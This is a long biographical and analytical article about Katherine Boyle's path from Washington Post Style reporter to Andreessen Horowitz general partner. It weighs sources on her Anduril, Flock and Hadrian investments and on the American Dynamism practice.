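# Katherine Boyle's career, from Washington Post reporter to Andreessen Horowitz general partner

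## Education and the Washington Post, 2004 to 2014

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and a former reporter for The Washington Post. She is a general partner at the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and a co-founder of American Dynamism, its team for aerospace, defense, manufacturing and infrastructure companies. The a16z biography *Katherine Boyle* credits her with coining that name and with investing early in Anduril, a defense company. Most of what is public about her first decade of work comes from her own recollections and from biographies published by employers and event organizers, so the few surviving documents from those years are important.

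### How a venture firm works

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership, hoping a few will grow very large. A venture firm raises a fund from outsiders such as pension funds and university endowments. Its senior investors, the general partners, choose the companies and share in the profits. The fund usually earns nothing from a start-up until another company buys it or its shares begin trading on a stock exchange.

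Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Nineteen of them together return $40 million. The twentieth sells for $3 billion, and the fund's 10% stake brings in another $300 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $340 million, with $300 million of that coming from one company. An investor in this business can therefore do well despite many failures, as long as they don't miss the rare success.

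Start-ups raise money in stages, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on, usually for larger sums. Each round creates new shares, so earlier investors' percentage shrinks unless they buy more. An investor may also join the company's board as a director, who votes on its decisions, or attend its meetings as an observer, without a vote. Larger investment firms divide their work among teams called practices, such as American Dynamism. Each practice invests in one field and may have its own fund.

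A fund's returns also arrive late. In the Acquired podcast episode *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022), Boyle and her hosts discussed the "J curve" that returns follow over time, going negative while the firm is paying for its stakes and climbing only when the successes pay out. Boyle said that companies that build physical things go deeper down the curve and often look unimpressive at Series A. Her example was the rocket company SpaceX, which lost three rockets before the fourth one worked.

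### Georgetown and Galway

Boyle grew up in Florida and went to Georgetown, a Jesuit university in Washington, in 2004 to study government because she wanted a career in politics. In May 2008, shortly before graduating, she described what had become of that plan in *Looking to Change the World, Finding a Changed Soul*, an essay for the student newspaper, The Hoya. She signed it as Katie Boyle, former chief of staff of the university's College Republicans.

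Boyle started her first unpaid internship before she moved into her dormitory. She then volunteered at the White House and worked on corporate campaigns and lobbying on K Street. Her role model was Mary Matalin, the Republican strategist. In her second year she began lobbying for a property rights group and specialized in intellectual property, researching and writing for pharmaceutical companies that wanted to protect their patents.

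Then her father, a doctor, died after a long illness. He had received the best medicines available, and Boyle wrote that she began to wonder how she could defend drug patents while feeling for families who would never see a doctor. She continued the work, and after a Jesuit at the university pressed her to reconcile the two commitments, she wrote, she began working with drug companies on ways to get medicines to the poor without weakening the patents. She named James Schall, a Jesuit professor, as perhaps the greatest influence on her years at Georgetown. Schall taught her that "the world is first changed within one's soul", and she wrote that she was leaving with more regard for Plato's dialogues than for her Rolodex.

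The essay is about property rights, religious duty and the needs of people who cannot get medicines. It does not mention newspapers or Silicon Valley. Boyle wrote that she had arrived with answers and would "leave only with questions", but did not say what work she would do next.

Before becoming a journalist, Boyle spent a year in Ireland on a Mitchell Scholarship, which pays for Americans to do a year of graduate study there, and took a master's degree at the National University of Ireland, Galway. a16z and a conference biography from the technology publisher O'Reilly, *Katherine Boyle* (2019), give her subject as public advocacy, while the US-Ireland Alliance, which sponsors the scholarship, says in its own *Katherine Boyle* that she studied "Intellectual Property and Development". Both could be correct if the first is the name of the degree and the second is what she worked on, which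 would have continued her Georgetown interests. The Alliance also credits Galway's writers and storytellers with turning her toward journalism.

### The Style section

Boyle told Acquired that she worked at the Post from 2010 to early 2014. She was a general assignment reporter, with no fixed beat, in Style, the culture and features section. She recalled that many of her colleagues there thought of themselves as writers first and reporters second, and prized stories of 3,000 to 5,000 words on subjects that no other desk would touch. A young reporter in Style, she said, aspired to write "ridiculous pieces about random things". The example she remembered best was a very long comparison of Sheetz and Wawa, two chains of roadside convenience stores. The model for such pieces was Tom Wolfe's reporting on American manners.

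O'Reilly's biography gives a grander account of her work, crediting her with "features and investigations" in every section of the paper except Sports. RealClearBooks' *Boyle's War* (2024), an extract from a profile by Maxwell Meyer of Arena Magazine, is closer to her own account and describes her as covering museums, subway singers and "other cultural minutiae".

*The voice that transports Metro riders* (Boyle, 2012), on the front of the Sunday Arts section of March 11, 2012, profiled one of the subway singers, Hisham Breedlove. He was a 29-year-old countertenor, a man who sings in the range of a female alto or soprano. Breedlove had practiced in Metro stations for almost a decade and had settled on Court House, in Virginia, for its acoustics. Boyle opens in the second person, with a commuter on the escalator who hears a faint warbling and cannot tell where it comes from. Breedlove lays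 out a shawl and a few shiny quarters "to attract attention", sips green tea and begins a setting of a Langston Hughes poem. A woman passing by opens her purse and finds no change. The profile is a good example of what Style's editors wanted, with a slight subject and close attention to sound.

In July 2013, Boyle wrote a very different piece for Wonkblog, the Post's policy blog. She was responding to a conversation at the Aspen Ideas Festival between Walter Isaacson, the president of the Aspen Institute, and Perry Chen, a founder of Kickstarter, a website where members of the public pledge money to creative projects. Chen said that the site had raised over $600 million for the arts, and Isaacson suggested that this might exceed what the federal government spent on the arts in a year. Boyle's piece was titled *Yes, Kickstarter raises more money for artists than the NEA* (2013), referring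 to the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal agency that makes arts grants. The rest of the headline introduced the piece as an explanation of why this was "not really surprising".

Chen's figure covered several years, so Boyle compared a single one. An extract in New Savanna's *Kickstarter Funds more Art than the National Endowment* (2013) preserves her numbers for 2012:

| | Amount in 2012 |
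|---|---|
| NEA's federal appropriation | $146 million |
| Share of it that went to grants (80 percent) | about $117 million |
| Kickstarter, all art-related projects | $323.6 million |
| Kickstarter, without design and video | about $124 million |

The last row excludes design and video projects, which she said made up $200 million of the Kickstarter total. The headline depends heavily on whether those projects count as art. Without them, Kickstarter raised slightly more than the NEA gave out in grants, but less than the agency's whole appropriation.

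Her main argument, which did not depend on the ranking, was that Kickstarter had made it easier for individuals to give to the arts, while the NEA did a different job. She wrote that individuals had always accounted for most American arts giving, that they had given $13 billion to arts and cultural charities in 2011, and that the NEA had never tried to compete with them.

Other writers picked the piece up within days. Marginal Revolution's *Kickstarter and the NEA* (2013) argued that she had made the federal side look too large, because 40 percent of the NEA's funds go to state and regional arts bodies, which have overheads of their own. A commentator in Literacy Policy's *Kickstarter and the NEA Are Completely Different Things* (2013) liked the column but complained that it took five paragraphs to reach its main point, and worried that readers would come away thinking a clever entrepreneur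 had outdone the government, the reverse of what Boyle had argued. In an op-ed defending the NEA, excerpted in Grantmakers in the Arts' *Starving the Arts*, Kickstarter's chief executive recalled reading the Post's headline with "humility and apprehension", fearing that people would take it as proof that private money alone could pay for the arts.

Boyle told Acquired nine years later that she had not been a technology reporter, yet every story she wrote concerned "technology touching old institutions" in some way. The Kickstarter column fits that description by subject, although it concluded that the technology had changed less than people supposed. The Breedlove profile does not fit. The only modern device in its front-page opening is the pair of ear buds that a commuter takes out to listen. The profile shows that "every" is wrong, as does the fondness for random subjects that Boyle expressed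 in the same interview. But she sometimes had three pieces in a single section, so these two cannot show how often she wrote about technology, and many of her museum stories may well have touched on it.

She had been describing her journalism this way for some time before 2022. Her US-Ireland Alliance biography says she wrote about media that evolve "in concert with technology". That passage probably dates from 2016, since it says she received her Stanford MBA "in June" and she graduated that year. By then she had already changed careers. Technology was most likely a real theme in her reporting, but it looked more prominent after she became an investor.

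### Leaving the Post

Boyle warned the hosts of Acquired that the story of why she left the Post would sound more forward-thinking than it was. "I was convinced I was going to be fired," she said. People at the paper feared bankruptcy. Whenever a colleague lost a job or took a buyout, a payment for leaving voluntarily, somebody wheeled a cake into the newsroom. The staff called these "cake-ins", and some Fridays had several, with people crying and celebrating at once. Pulitzer Prize winners were among those leaving.

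Boyle was one of the youngest on her team and worked seven days a week. About six months before she left, her editor took her to lunch and told her losing her would be painful, "but you are young enough to do something new with your life". Boyle took this as kindness and still does. Around 2019 they met for drinks, and the editor told her she had been good but could have been great, which made Boyle cry.

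Boyle left journalism because she faced the prospect of losing her job. She said she chose California because technology seemed to her the biggest story of the time and she wanted to be part of it, and because moving west was the traditional American way to start from scratch. She went to Stanford for an MBA.

Boyle left the Post in early 2014, some months after Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought it. He agreed to the purchase in August 2013 and completed it that October. Her statement that she left "right as" he bought the paper is therefore slightly imprecise, as is RealClearBooks's description of him as a very recent buyer in the spring of 2014. The lunch with her editor would have taken place in the second half of 2013, close to the sale, so the fear of bankruptcy belongs mainly to the last years of the Graham family's ownership. By the time Boyle resigned, one of the richest people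 in the world owned the Post, which made insolvency unlikely, though individual reporters could still lose their jobs.

Boyle is the only source here for the mood in the Post's newsroom. David Rosenthal, a friend of hers and one of the podcast's hosts, gave her account some support from his experience at a rival paper. He had worked on the business side of The Wall Street Journal a few years earlier and remembered relief there that the paper belonged to News Corp, a large media group, since it could not have survived alone.

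### Reporting and investing

Boyle's colleagues in the Post's Style section tried to notice odd movements in society early and be the first to talk to the people in them, before anyone knew what the movements meant. She told Acquired that venture capitalists do the same, except that most such movements now start on the internet. She prefers this comparison to the one people usually have in mind when they ask what the two jobs have in common, though she also accepts theirs, which is that an investigative reporter would be good at due diligence, the checking investors do before they commit money.

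She stresses the difference in how people respond. As a student in California, she was astonished that busy founders and investors answered her emails. She thought they did so because a student might become an employee or start the next big company, whereas a reporter could only collect information and perhaps derail a plan. In Washington, however, nobody turned the press down, because officials and consultants trade in information.

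From this she draws a broader contrast between cultures of scarcity and abundance. "Only one story can be the front page story", she said, and only one person can hold the most power, while a venture capitalist can own a whole portfolio of winners. Ben Gilbert, the other host, objected that the federal government had been growing for a century, which hardly looks like scarcity. Boyle replied that people in Washington compete for power, and that bigger budgets do not create more of it. Her answer is fair, but her picture of venture capital is too rosy. Venture returns depend on a few very large successes, and she said elsewhere in the interview that aerospace and defense have "finite talent", which tends to collect in one company. Her more personal point, that starting out in a dying industry taught her "what death looks like versus momentum", is harder to dispute.

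Boyle speaks fondly of the journalism she left. Some of her colleagues would not vote because of the stories they covered, and she admired that and took pride in her own neutrality. She remembers no sense of war between reporters and the technology industry. Since then, she argued, many self-described activists have entered the profession, partly because of Donald Trump's election and especially Twitter. She said social media made individual journalists more powerful than the institutions that employed them. She offered no figures for any of this, and she had a stake in part of it. Her example of a company that had gained from the shift was Substack, which lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers and in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. She later joined the board of The Free Press, a publication that grew up on Substack.

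## Stanford, Founders Fund and General Catalyst, 2014 to 2021

Boyle has often described her move from Washington to Stanford in 2014 as the worst culture shock of her life. She told the defense podcast Building the Base that everything she had read tied Silicon Valley to the national security world, but when she arrived "no one was talking about defense". In Aleph's *Andreessen GP Katherine Boyle on the Battle for America's Future* (2025), she said that nobody was investing in aerospace, defense or national security then. This is an overstatement, since SpaceX and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, already had venture investors. Boyle also recalled on Building the Base that around 2014 and 2015 a small group was discussing how software and artificial intelligence companies might work with the military, and that she sought those people out.

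In 2015 Ash Carter, then the defense secretary, set up an office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to help start-ups win military contracts. In a January 2022 interview on the podcast Acquisition Talk, Boyle compared defense officials' visits to Silicon Valley in those years to a royal tour.

At the business school she worked as a research and teaching assistant to Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence agencies. According to O'Reilly's biography, she helped with their course and their book, *Political Risk*, on how companies can anticipate political trouble. The subject was good preparation, because many of the start-ups she later backed had to deal with regulators or public agencies.

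### The email to Peter Thiel

While at Stanford, Boyle became interested in the writings of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir who leads the venture firm Founders Fund. She emailed him without an introduction, and he forwarded the message to Trae Stephens, an early Palantir employee who had recently joined Founders Fund. Boyle interned at the firm in the summer of 2015, working on its investments in defense start-ups.

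Margaux MacColl told this story in a profile of Boyle for The Information, a technology news site. The official a16z biography does not mention Founders Fund, but the hosts of Acquired and the 20VC podcast episode *What Is Founder Narrative Fit* (2020) do. The episode's full title mistakenly gives her former newspaper as The New York Times. When TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, asked her for job advice in three words, she answered "Send cold emails".

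The internship brought her close to the origins of Anduril. According to the encyclopedia article *Anduril Industries*, Stephens had met Palmer Luckey, the inventor of the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset, at a Founders Fund retreat in British Columbia in June 2014. Three years later, they started the company with three other founders.

### From associate to partner

General Catalyst hired Boyle as an associate in 2016, the year she finished her MBA. Associates at venture firms find and research companies, and usually need a more senior colleague's approval to invest. The Network Search, which compiles career histories, lists her as a principal, the next rank up, from 2017 to 2019 and as a partner in 2020 and 2021.

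Better sources support most of this. A Washington Post newsletter from January 2019, reposted by Technologisimple (2019), and O'Reilly's biography from that March both call her a principal. General Catalyst's *Building an Enduring Team* (2020) announced her promotion to partner in January 2020, along with those of Alex Tran and Peter Boyce II. The date of her first promotion, 2017, comes only from the compiled history. a16z adds that she co-led General Catalyst's seed investing but doesn't say when.

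Boyle told TheBridge that everyone at the firm was a generalist, but that she leaned toward new technology in heavily regulated fields and toward companies that sold to the government. Many venture firms disliked such companies. She saw an advantage in regulation, because once a company has met rules that are expensive to satisfy, those rules can protect it from later competitors.

### Why investors avoided defense

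Boyle told a conference audience that she used to get "laughed out of rooms" when she brought up selling technology to the military (Fortune, 2024). Some of the hostility was moral. She recalled on Acquired that when she backed Anduril, defense was deeply unpopular in San Francisco and people often asked her why she thought such work was good.

Investors also had sound financial reasons to avoid defense. General Catalyst's *Investing in Defense* (2019), an essay signed by Hemant Taneja and the firm's team, sums them up as "mergers, margins and interest rates".

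Large drug companies regularly buy unprofitable start-ups for their research, which gives venture funds a way to cash out. Defense contractors mostly bought small companies that already made a profit, so a fast-growing start-up that was losing money had few likely buyers.

Margins were low because of cost-plus pricing, in which the government pays a contractor's costs and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $8 million. If the contractor's engineers find a way to do it for $60 million, the government saves $40 million and the contractor still earns $8 million. Its next fee may be smaller, since the work now looks cheaper. A software company that sells at a set price is much more attractive to an investor because it keeps what it saves.

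Low interest rates made money cheap, and venture firms put more of it into companies with difficult engineering problems. But a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars has to become very large before its investors do well. Among companies that earned most of their revenue from government, the essay named only SpaceX as a clear venture-backed success.

The Pentagon was also a difficult customer. It often wrote pages of requirements for how a supplier should solve a problem, while software companies preferred to build a product first and then sell it. Around 30% of the 2018 defense contracting budget went to five companies, all much older than the internet.

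General Catalyst knew defense better than most firms. It says it bought BBN, the research company that built the forerunner of the internet, and sold it to the defense contractor Raytheon in 2009. It later invested in OGSystems, which analyzed geographic data for intelligence agencies. In 2017 Boyle was arguing for an unpopular investment, but she had to persuade colleagues whose firm had already made money from defense.

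### The case for Anduril

Anduril makes drones, surveillance towers, underwater vehicles and counter-drone systems. Its software, Lattice, connects sensors and weapons so an operator can run them as one system. Contrary Research lists the five founders as Luckey, Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joseph Chen. The company had revenue of $2 billion in 2025 and about 7,000 employees in 2026, according to a newer version of *Anduril Industries*.

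Boyle explained her reasoning on the Venture Stories podcast, in remarks quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The investment thesis behind Anduril* (2021). The founders wanted to sell finished products to a customer that did not know how to buy them. In 70 years, nobody had built a defense contractor of the size they had in mind. General Catalyst talked to experts from Palantir and Oculus and found the plan more convincing the more it investigated, but still very hard to carry out. If this team could change what the Pentagon bought and how, the company would be "extraordinarily massive".

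A venture fund can accept that "if" because one huge success can pay for many failures. By June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Boyle was more certain in retrospect. She told Acquired that Anduril was one of the clearest investments she had ever made, and that her years in Washington had helped her see that people would change their minds about defense.

Her confidence in the founders also came from knowing one of them, Stephens, who had taken her on as an intern two years before he helped start Anduril. She told Acquisition Talk that Silicon Valley "is a network" in which who you know affects whether you succeed, and her own route to Anduril is a fair example.

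### The just war memo

General Catalyst joined Anduril's seed round in 2017. Julia Black reported in a 2025 New York Times profile of Boyle that the firm invested $2 million and that Boyle supported the investment with a 16-page memo on just war theory. The investment equaled 0.04% of the about $5 billion that the firm managed by 2019, so the firm was probably more worried about its reputation than about losing the money.

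Just war theory is a body of thought about when war can be morally permissible and how people may fight it. Augustine laid much of its Christian foundation around the start of the fifth century. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas set three conditions for going to war: a legitimate authority must decide on it, the cause must be just, and the intention must be right. Later thinkers added that war must be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success, and not do more harm than good. During the fighting, soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, and any unintended harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with what the attack achieves. A theologian interviewed by Catholic University called the tradition central to Catholic moral theology, and Boyle had studied under Jesuits at Georgetown.

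The memo appears never to have been published, so its exact argument is unknown. The theory was written for rulers and soldiers, and applying it to an investor takes several steps. If every war is wrong, then financing weapons is wrong too. If a country may justly defend itself, then somebody may justly make and finance the weapons it needs. An investor then has to ask who will use the products and what the products will do. Anduril meant to sell to the US military, which answers to an elected government, and better sensors might help soldiers tell fighters from civilians.

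There are good objections to this. A legitimate government can fight an unjust war, and a supplier cannot then take its products back. Weapons that put fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk may make its leaders more willing to use force, which weakens the rule that war must be a last resort. An investor also has to decide whether to fund a product years before anyone knows which wars it will be used in.

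Boyle said at the Fortune conference in 2024 that the aim was to make sure that a future war did not happen, and that if it did, it was quick or precise. Precision is directly relevant to the rules for protecting civilians. Her claim about prevention is harder to assess, because it depends on whether an adversary would back down when faced with better weapons.

### The Series B and the valuation

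According to MacColl, Boyle met David Ulevitch of Andreessen Horowitz, her next employer, in 2019, while their firms were competing to invest more in Anduril. The firms eventually agreed to lead Anduril's Series B together, and General Catalyst's essay, published that October, confirms that the firm co-led the round. In the essay, General Catalyst also urged the Pentagon to stop spreading small contracts among thousands of start-ups and to give the best ones large production orders. Anduril stood to gain from this advice, though it may still have been sound.

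In June 2025 investors valued Anduril at about $30 billion, making it one of the 13 most valuable private companies in the world, according to figures cited by Fortune (2025). In May 2026 it raised another $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, the latest round listed in Fundbat's *Anduril Industries*. Calculating what General Catalyst gained from the $2 million seed investment would also require knowing the firm's initial share of Anduril, how much later rounds reduced that share, and what the firm bought or sold afterward.

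### Director or observer?

Sources disagree about whether Boyle sat on Anduril's board. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists her as a member since March 2019. Draftboard, another online directory, lists her as a board observer, a role without a vote.

Andreessen Horowitz's biography of Boyle, the best source for her current board roles, lists three start-ups where she is a director and two where she is an observer. Anduril is not among them. Aleph and the investment firm StepStone Group published biographies in 2025 that also list board roles at other companies and describe her only as an early investor in Anduril.

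Boyle's role at Anduril before 2022 is less clear. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists Taneja, the General Catalyst partner she reported to, as an Anduril director. An investing firm normally gets one seat at most, so Taneja more likely held the voting seat and Boyle was an observer, if she had a formal role at all. A dated list of directors from Anduril would show who held the seat.

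### Other investments and the 2018 article

Boyle's other main defense investment at General Catalyst was Vannevar Labs, which builds artificial intelligence tools for intelligence agencies. She invested in its first round, and General Catalyst described the company as a recent investment in October 2019.

20VC also credits her with leading investments in Nova Credit, which helps immigrants use their credit histories from abroad; Spring Discovery, a drug research company; and AirMap, which made software for managing drone traffic. The Org links her to Ophelia, an online treatment service for opioid addiction. When Ulevitch announced in 2021 that a16z had hired her, he described her investments as ranging from the opioid epidemic to national security.

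In 2018 Boyle returned to The Washington Post as a contributor to write about what such companies had in common. As she later summarized the article on Acquired, she argued that Silicon Valley was already doing much of the government's work but did not think of it that way or want anyone to talk about it. SpaceX was working for NASA, and Palantir for intelligence agencies. She also included Uber and Lyft because they were changing how people got around cities, which had largely been the job of public transportation.

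The argument is persuasive for SpaceX and Palantir, whose government customers decide what they want and pay for it. It is weaker for Uber and Lyft. A city bus service has to run unprofitable routes and answer to elected officials, while a ride-hailing company can set its own prices and leave cities where it loses money. Boyle told Acquired that the change was happening whether people thought it good or bad, but it still matters a great deal to passengers whether a company works for their city or competes with it.

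In January 2019, Boyle told the Post's newsletter that the next big defense contractor might come from Silicon Valley because the military was "moving away from hardware and battleships". General Catalyst already owned part of Anduril, a leading candidate. Anduril has since become a large maker of hardware, though its machines depend on software.

### Civic technology and Miami

In early 2021 General Catalyst put Boyle in charge of a new line of investment it called civic technology. The label covered start-ups that sold to government or worked in fields that government regulates or funds, including defense, infrastructure and education. Much of her work since 2016 already fit this description. The Wall Street Journal and Fortune covered the plan in May, and Fast Company followed in June with the headline "Forget ad optimization: This VC wants to invest in startups working on real problems".

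Boyle ran the new line from Miami. Fortune and Fast Company reported on the move that spring, when she presented it as a deliberate choice to work outside technology centers such as the San Francisco Bay Area and Austin. But in 2025 she told Aleph that she had gone to Florida during the pandemic to stay with family, partly because of California's curfews, and had expected to return to San Francisco. She was already in Florida when Miami's mayor, Francis Suarez, responded to talk of moving Silicon Valley to his city by asking "How can I help?" Both accounts could be true if she went to Florida temporarily and then chose to stay.

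She also told Aleph that leaving Silicon Valley was the greatest political act of her life. But she no longer put much emphasis on Miami as a technology center, and accepted that people investing in artificial intelligence had good reason to be in San Francisco. South Florida was practical for her because her companies sold to the government and she could fly to Washington and back in a day. She had led the civic technology line for less than a year when Andreessen Horowitz announced on October 1, 2021, that it had hired her.

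## Andreessen Horowitz and the American Dynamism practice, 2021 to 2026

David Ulevitch, who had met Boyle when their firms were both pursuing Anduril, wrote the a16z post announcing her as the firm's newest general partner. He said she would start later that year and recalled that founders of the best companies in defense and public safety kept asking whether he and his colleagues knew her. They went to her for advice on strategy and fundraising whether or not she had invested in them.

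Margaux MacColl reported in The Information that Boyle moved for a different reason. She wrote that Boyle disagreed with General Catalyst's unwillingness to invest in Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read license plates. Andreessen Horowitz already owned part of Flock. Both explanations can be true, and the new job also came with a more senior title and a practice to build.

### Flock Safety

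Boyle told Acquired how Flock began. Garrett Langley, an Atlanta entrepreneur who had already built one small company, wondered why so many crimes went unsolved when cameras were everywhere. He reasoned that most criminals use a car, so a record of passing cars would give the police leads. License plate readers were expensive at the time, so Langley built a small one and sold it to homeowners' associations. Local television covered cases that the cameras had helped to solve, including child kidnappings, and police chiefs began to call. By June 2022 Flock was in 30 states.

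Boyle thought Flock was a perfect example of what she was looking for, because it met a civic need and began with other customers before selling to government. She supports her claim that the cameras work with a few striking cases, which can't show whether crime fell more in neighborhoods that bought them than in similar ones that didn't. She also stressed that Langley wanted to track "cars, not people", but a plate number can be traced to a registered owner, so the distinction protects people less than it seems to.

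Ulevitch sits on Flock's board. According to Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, a Super Bowl advertisement raised fears of mass surveillance and ended Flock's partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business. Ulevitch responded that elected leaders make the laws, with plenty of oversight, and that some places will accept license plate readers in exchange for less crime. This is a good answer when a city council votes on a police contract, but a poor one for a homeowners' association, because its cameras also record drivers who have no vote there.

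### Who coined the name

The firm's biography credits Boyle with coining "American Dynamism". But Ulevitch wrote in his announcement, published before she started work, that several people at the firm had spent the last few years focusing on fields that promote "American dynamism". He listed defense, national security and public safety, along with housing, education and healthcare, the "slow sectors" where consumer costs were rising fastest.

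Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm with Marc Andreessen, has given an account that fits both statements. In a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a 2025 conversation, he recalled that he and Andreessen already believed American business and American defense had to come back together, but had no plan for it. Ulevitch then told them about a woman he wanted to recruit, and she proposed the name when they spoke to her. If Horowitz remembers correctly, Boyle suggested the name before the firm hired her, and Ulevitch then applied it to work his colleagues had begun without her.

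Horowitz was speaking about four years later, in a conversation that included Boyle, so his recollection may favor her. It is consistent with the launch post, though. *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022) says that the firm used the term in 2021 but left it "largely undefined". Boyle has a good claim to the name and wrote its first full definition. The firm's interest in these companies predated the name, and Andreessen credited the ideas behind the practice to "David and then Katherine".

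### The launch essay

The practice opened on January 14, 2022. A short post by Ulevitch and Boyle invited founders to get in touch and named five companies the firm had already invested in, including Anduril, Flock and the drone maker Skydio. Boyle made the argument for the practice in a longer essay, *Building American Dynamism* (2022).

Boyle began her argument with *The Decadent Society*, a book by the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat about stagnation in the West. She agreed with him that American institutions were failing, and cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the loss of trust in schools and doctors during the pandemic. But she thought he was wrong about technology, which she believed was the one sector that had kept growing through innovation for 25 years. By then, the six most valuable American companies were all technology companies, while none of the top six had been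 in 1996. She concluded that the only way to reverse the decline was for technologists to build companies that "support the national interest".

The last step is the weakest. The value of Apple or Google shows that technology companies are very good at selling phones, software and advertising, but it is poor evidence that start-ups would do as well in schools or housing, where public bodies decide much of what a company may do and who pays for it.

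Boyle gave three reasons for starting in 2022:

- **Money.** Investors had more capital than they could easily place, and she thought they allocated it better than officials because their pay depends on results.
- **Talent.** Ambitious young people who would once have joined the government were starting companies.
- **The customer.** Officials who used good software at home had become frustrated with 20-year-old programs at work.

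To support the first point, she compared the roughly $1 trillion invested in American venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. She attributed the difference in outcomes to incentives. But venture investors can pick the most promising companies and abandon the rest, while an army has to take on the task politicians give it.

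American venture firms raised almost $223 billion for new funds in 2022 but $66.1 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Defense companies kept attracting money despite the decline, so Boyle's thesis turned out to depend less on abundant capital than she had suggested.

### Which companies qualify

Boyle told Acquired that an American Dynamism company should support the national interest and will usually have government as its customer, competitor or regulator. The launch post listed aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chains and manufacturing. It left out healthcare, which had been on Ulevitch's earlier list. Boyle mentioned that the firm had a separate fund for healthcare.

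The test is very broad. Government regulates almost every large industry, and most founders could explain how their company helps the country. Gilbert, the podcast host, asked how anyone could argue with it. Boyle replied that the objections were practical, since these fields have powerful incumbents, heavy regulation and physical products. The list has become shorter. By November 2026, the firm's biography of Boyle said the practice covered aerospace, defense, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, and did not mention schools or housing.

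### More capital, more time

A company that makes rockets or machine parts has to pay for equipment and failed prototypes before it can sell much. Boyle said such companies may need more money at the beginning and may stay private longer.

Both of these reduce an early investor's return. Suppose a fund buys 10% of a software start-up and 10% of a rocket start-up, and each company sells 15% of itself to new investors in every later funding round. The software start-up needs two more rounds, which leaves the fund with about 7.2%. The rocket start-up needs six, which leaves the fund with about 3.8%. The rocket company has to become almost twice as valuable for the fund to make the same amount, and it will probably take years longer to get there. Boyle's case depends on these companies becoming very large, as SpaceX did.

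### Few competitors

Boyle also expects less competition in aerospace and defense than in consumer or business software, where, she told Acquired, three or four start-ups often chase the same market. She said the scarce talent in aerospace and defense gathers at the leading company, which can then expand into neighboring products. By the middle of its life, such a company is "really just competing against themselves" and the old contractors.

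Boyle's own essay gives reasons to doubt her prediction that talent will collect in one company per field. She described a "glut" of venture-backed aerospace companies and wrote that successful defense start-ups had fast followers. Ulevitch said in the 2025 conversation that there would be more than one Anduril, and probably several large companies in each field. He also blamed mergers among the old defense contractors for delays, cost overruns and weak competition on price. If Boyle is right, investors will do well, but the Pentagon could end up with the same problems with newer suppliers.

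### Why it is not impact investing

Boyle rejects the impact and ESG labels for American Dynamism. Impact investors seek a social benefit as well as a financial return, and some accept a lower return to get it. ESG investors judge companies partly on their environmental, social and governance record. Boyle told Acquired that she did not expect "incremental returns" and that American Dynamism was a great place for the top venture firms to invest. In later remarks that a16z published, she called the practice a strategy for making money and denied that it was a marketing gimmick or "ESG-adjacent nonsense".

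The firm chooses a field partly for the national interest, but it chooses which companies to back by the prospect of a very large return. A country may badly need cheaper school buildings or a second supplier of some basic component, yet a venture fund has little reason to invest in a company that could never be worth billions.

### Hadrian

The practice's first formal investment was in Hadrian, a Los Angeles company that makes precision parts for rockets, satellites and weapons. Large aerospace companies buy many of these parts from small machine shops. In a conversation published by a16z, a Hadrian speaker said there were about 4,000 such shops, with $50 billion in combined revenue. Their owners were 62 years old on average. Boyle told Acquired that many owners wanted to retire and had children who could not or would not take over.

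Chris Power, Hadrian's founder, had moved to the United States from Australia. According to Boyle's *Investing in Hadrian* (2022), he first tried the usual private equity approach and raised a small fund to make existing shops more efficient. After talking to hundreds of shops, he concluded that it would not work. Buying a shop does not train a machinist to replace the one who is leaving, and Boyle said that adding modern software to old shops was technically almost impossible. Power gave his investors their money back and started building factories from scratch.

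His idea was to automate as much of the machining as possible, so that people without years of experience could do the rest. In 2022 Hadrian raised $90 million in two linked rounds, one led by Lux Capital and the other by Andreessen Horowitz, and Boyle joined its board. Hadrian's *Series A & A-Prime Announcement* reported just over 40 staff, up from six a year earlier, and one factory running in Hawthorne, California. The company said it could make spaceflight-grade parts ten times faster than traditional suppliers and over 40% more efficiently. Those figures are self-reported and come from a fundraising announcement, so the large customers that came later are better evidence of what Hadrian could do.

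By August 2026 Hadrian had almost three million square feet of space across four sites, according to Dina's *Hadrian raises $1.37bn at a near-$8bn defence valuation* (2026). It supplied Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril, and the US Navy had chosen it to mass-produce submarine parts in Alabama. Andreessen Horowitz took part in its new $1.37 billion funding round, which valued the company at $7.87 billion, up from $1.6 billion in January. Dina names JPMorgan's investment group as the anchor investor, while a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Manufacturing company Hadrian valued at US$7.87 billion in latest funding round* (2026), lists five other firms as co-leaders. The two reports are compatible because an anchor investor commits a large sum but doesn't necessarily set the terms.

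Hadrian's valuation is an excellent result for Boyle on paper, but investors set it, and it is little evidence of profit. Hadrian also sells to Anduril, another Andreessen Horowitz investment, so a fall in defense spending could hurt both companies.

Boyle also hoped Hadrian would give young people skilled work they could be proud of. Power plans to nearly triple the workforce to 2,000 within a year, which implies that Hadrian employed around 700 people in August 2026. The company has grown rapidly from 40 employees, but its workforce is still small compared with that of 4,000 machine shops. The automation that attracts investors to Hadrian also limits how many machinists it needs.

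### The funds and the team

In April 2024, Horowitz announced in *New Funds, New Era* that the firm had raised $7.2 billion, including $600 million for American Dynamism. a16z's *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (2025) calls this a dedicated fund, and Axios lists its successor as "American Dynamism Fund 2". The firm presumably made the practice's early investments, including Hadrian, from its other funds.

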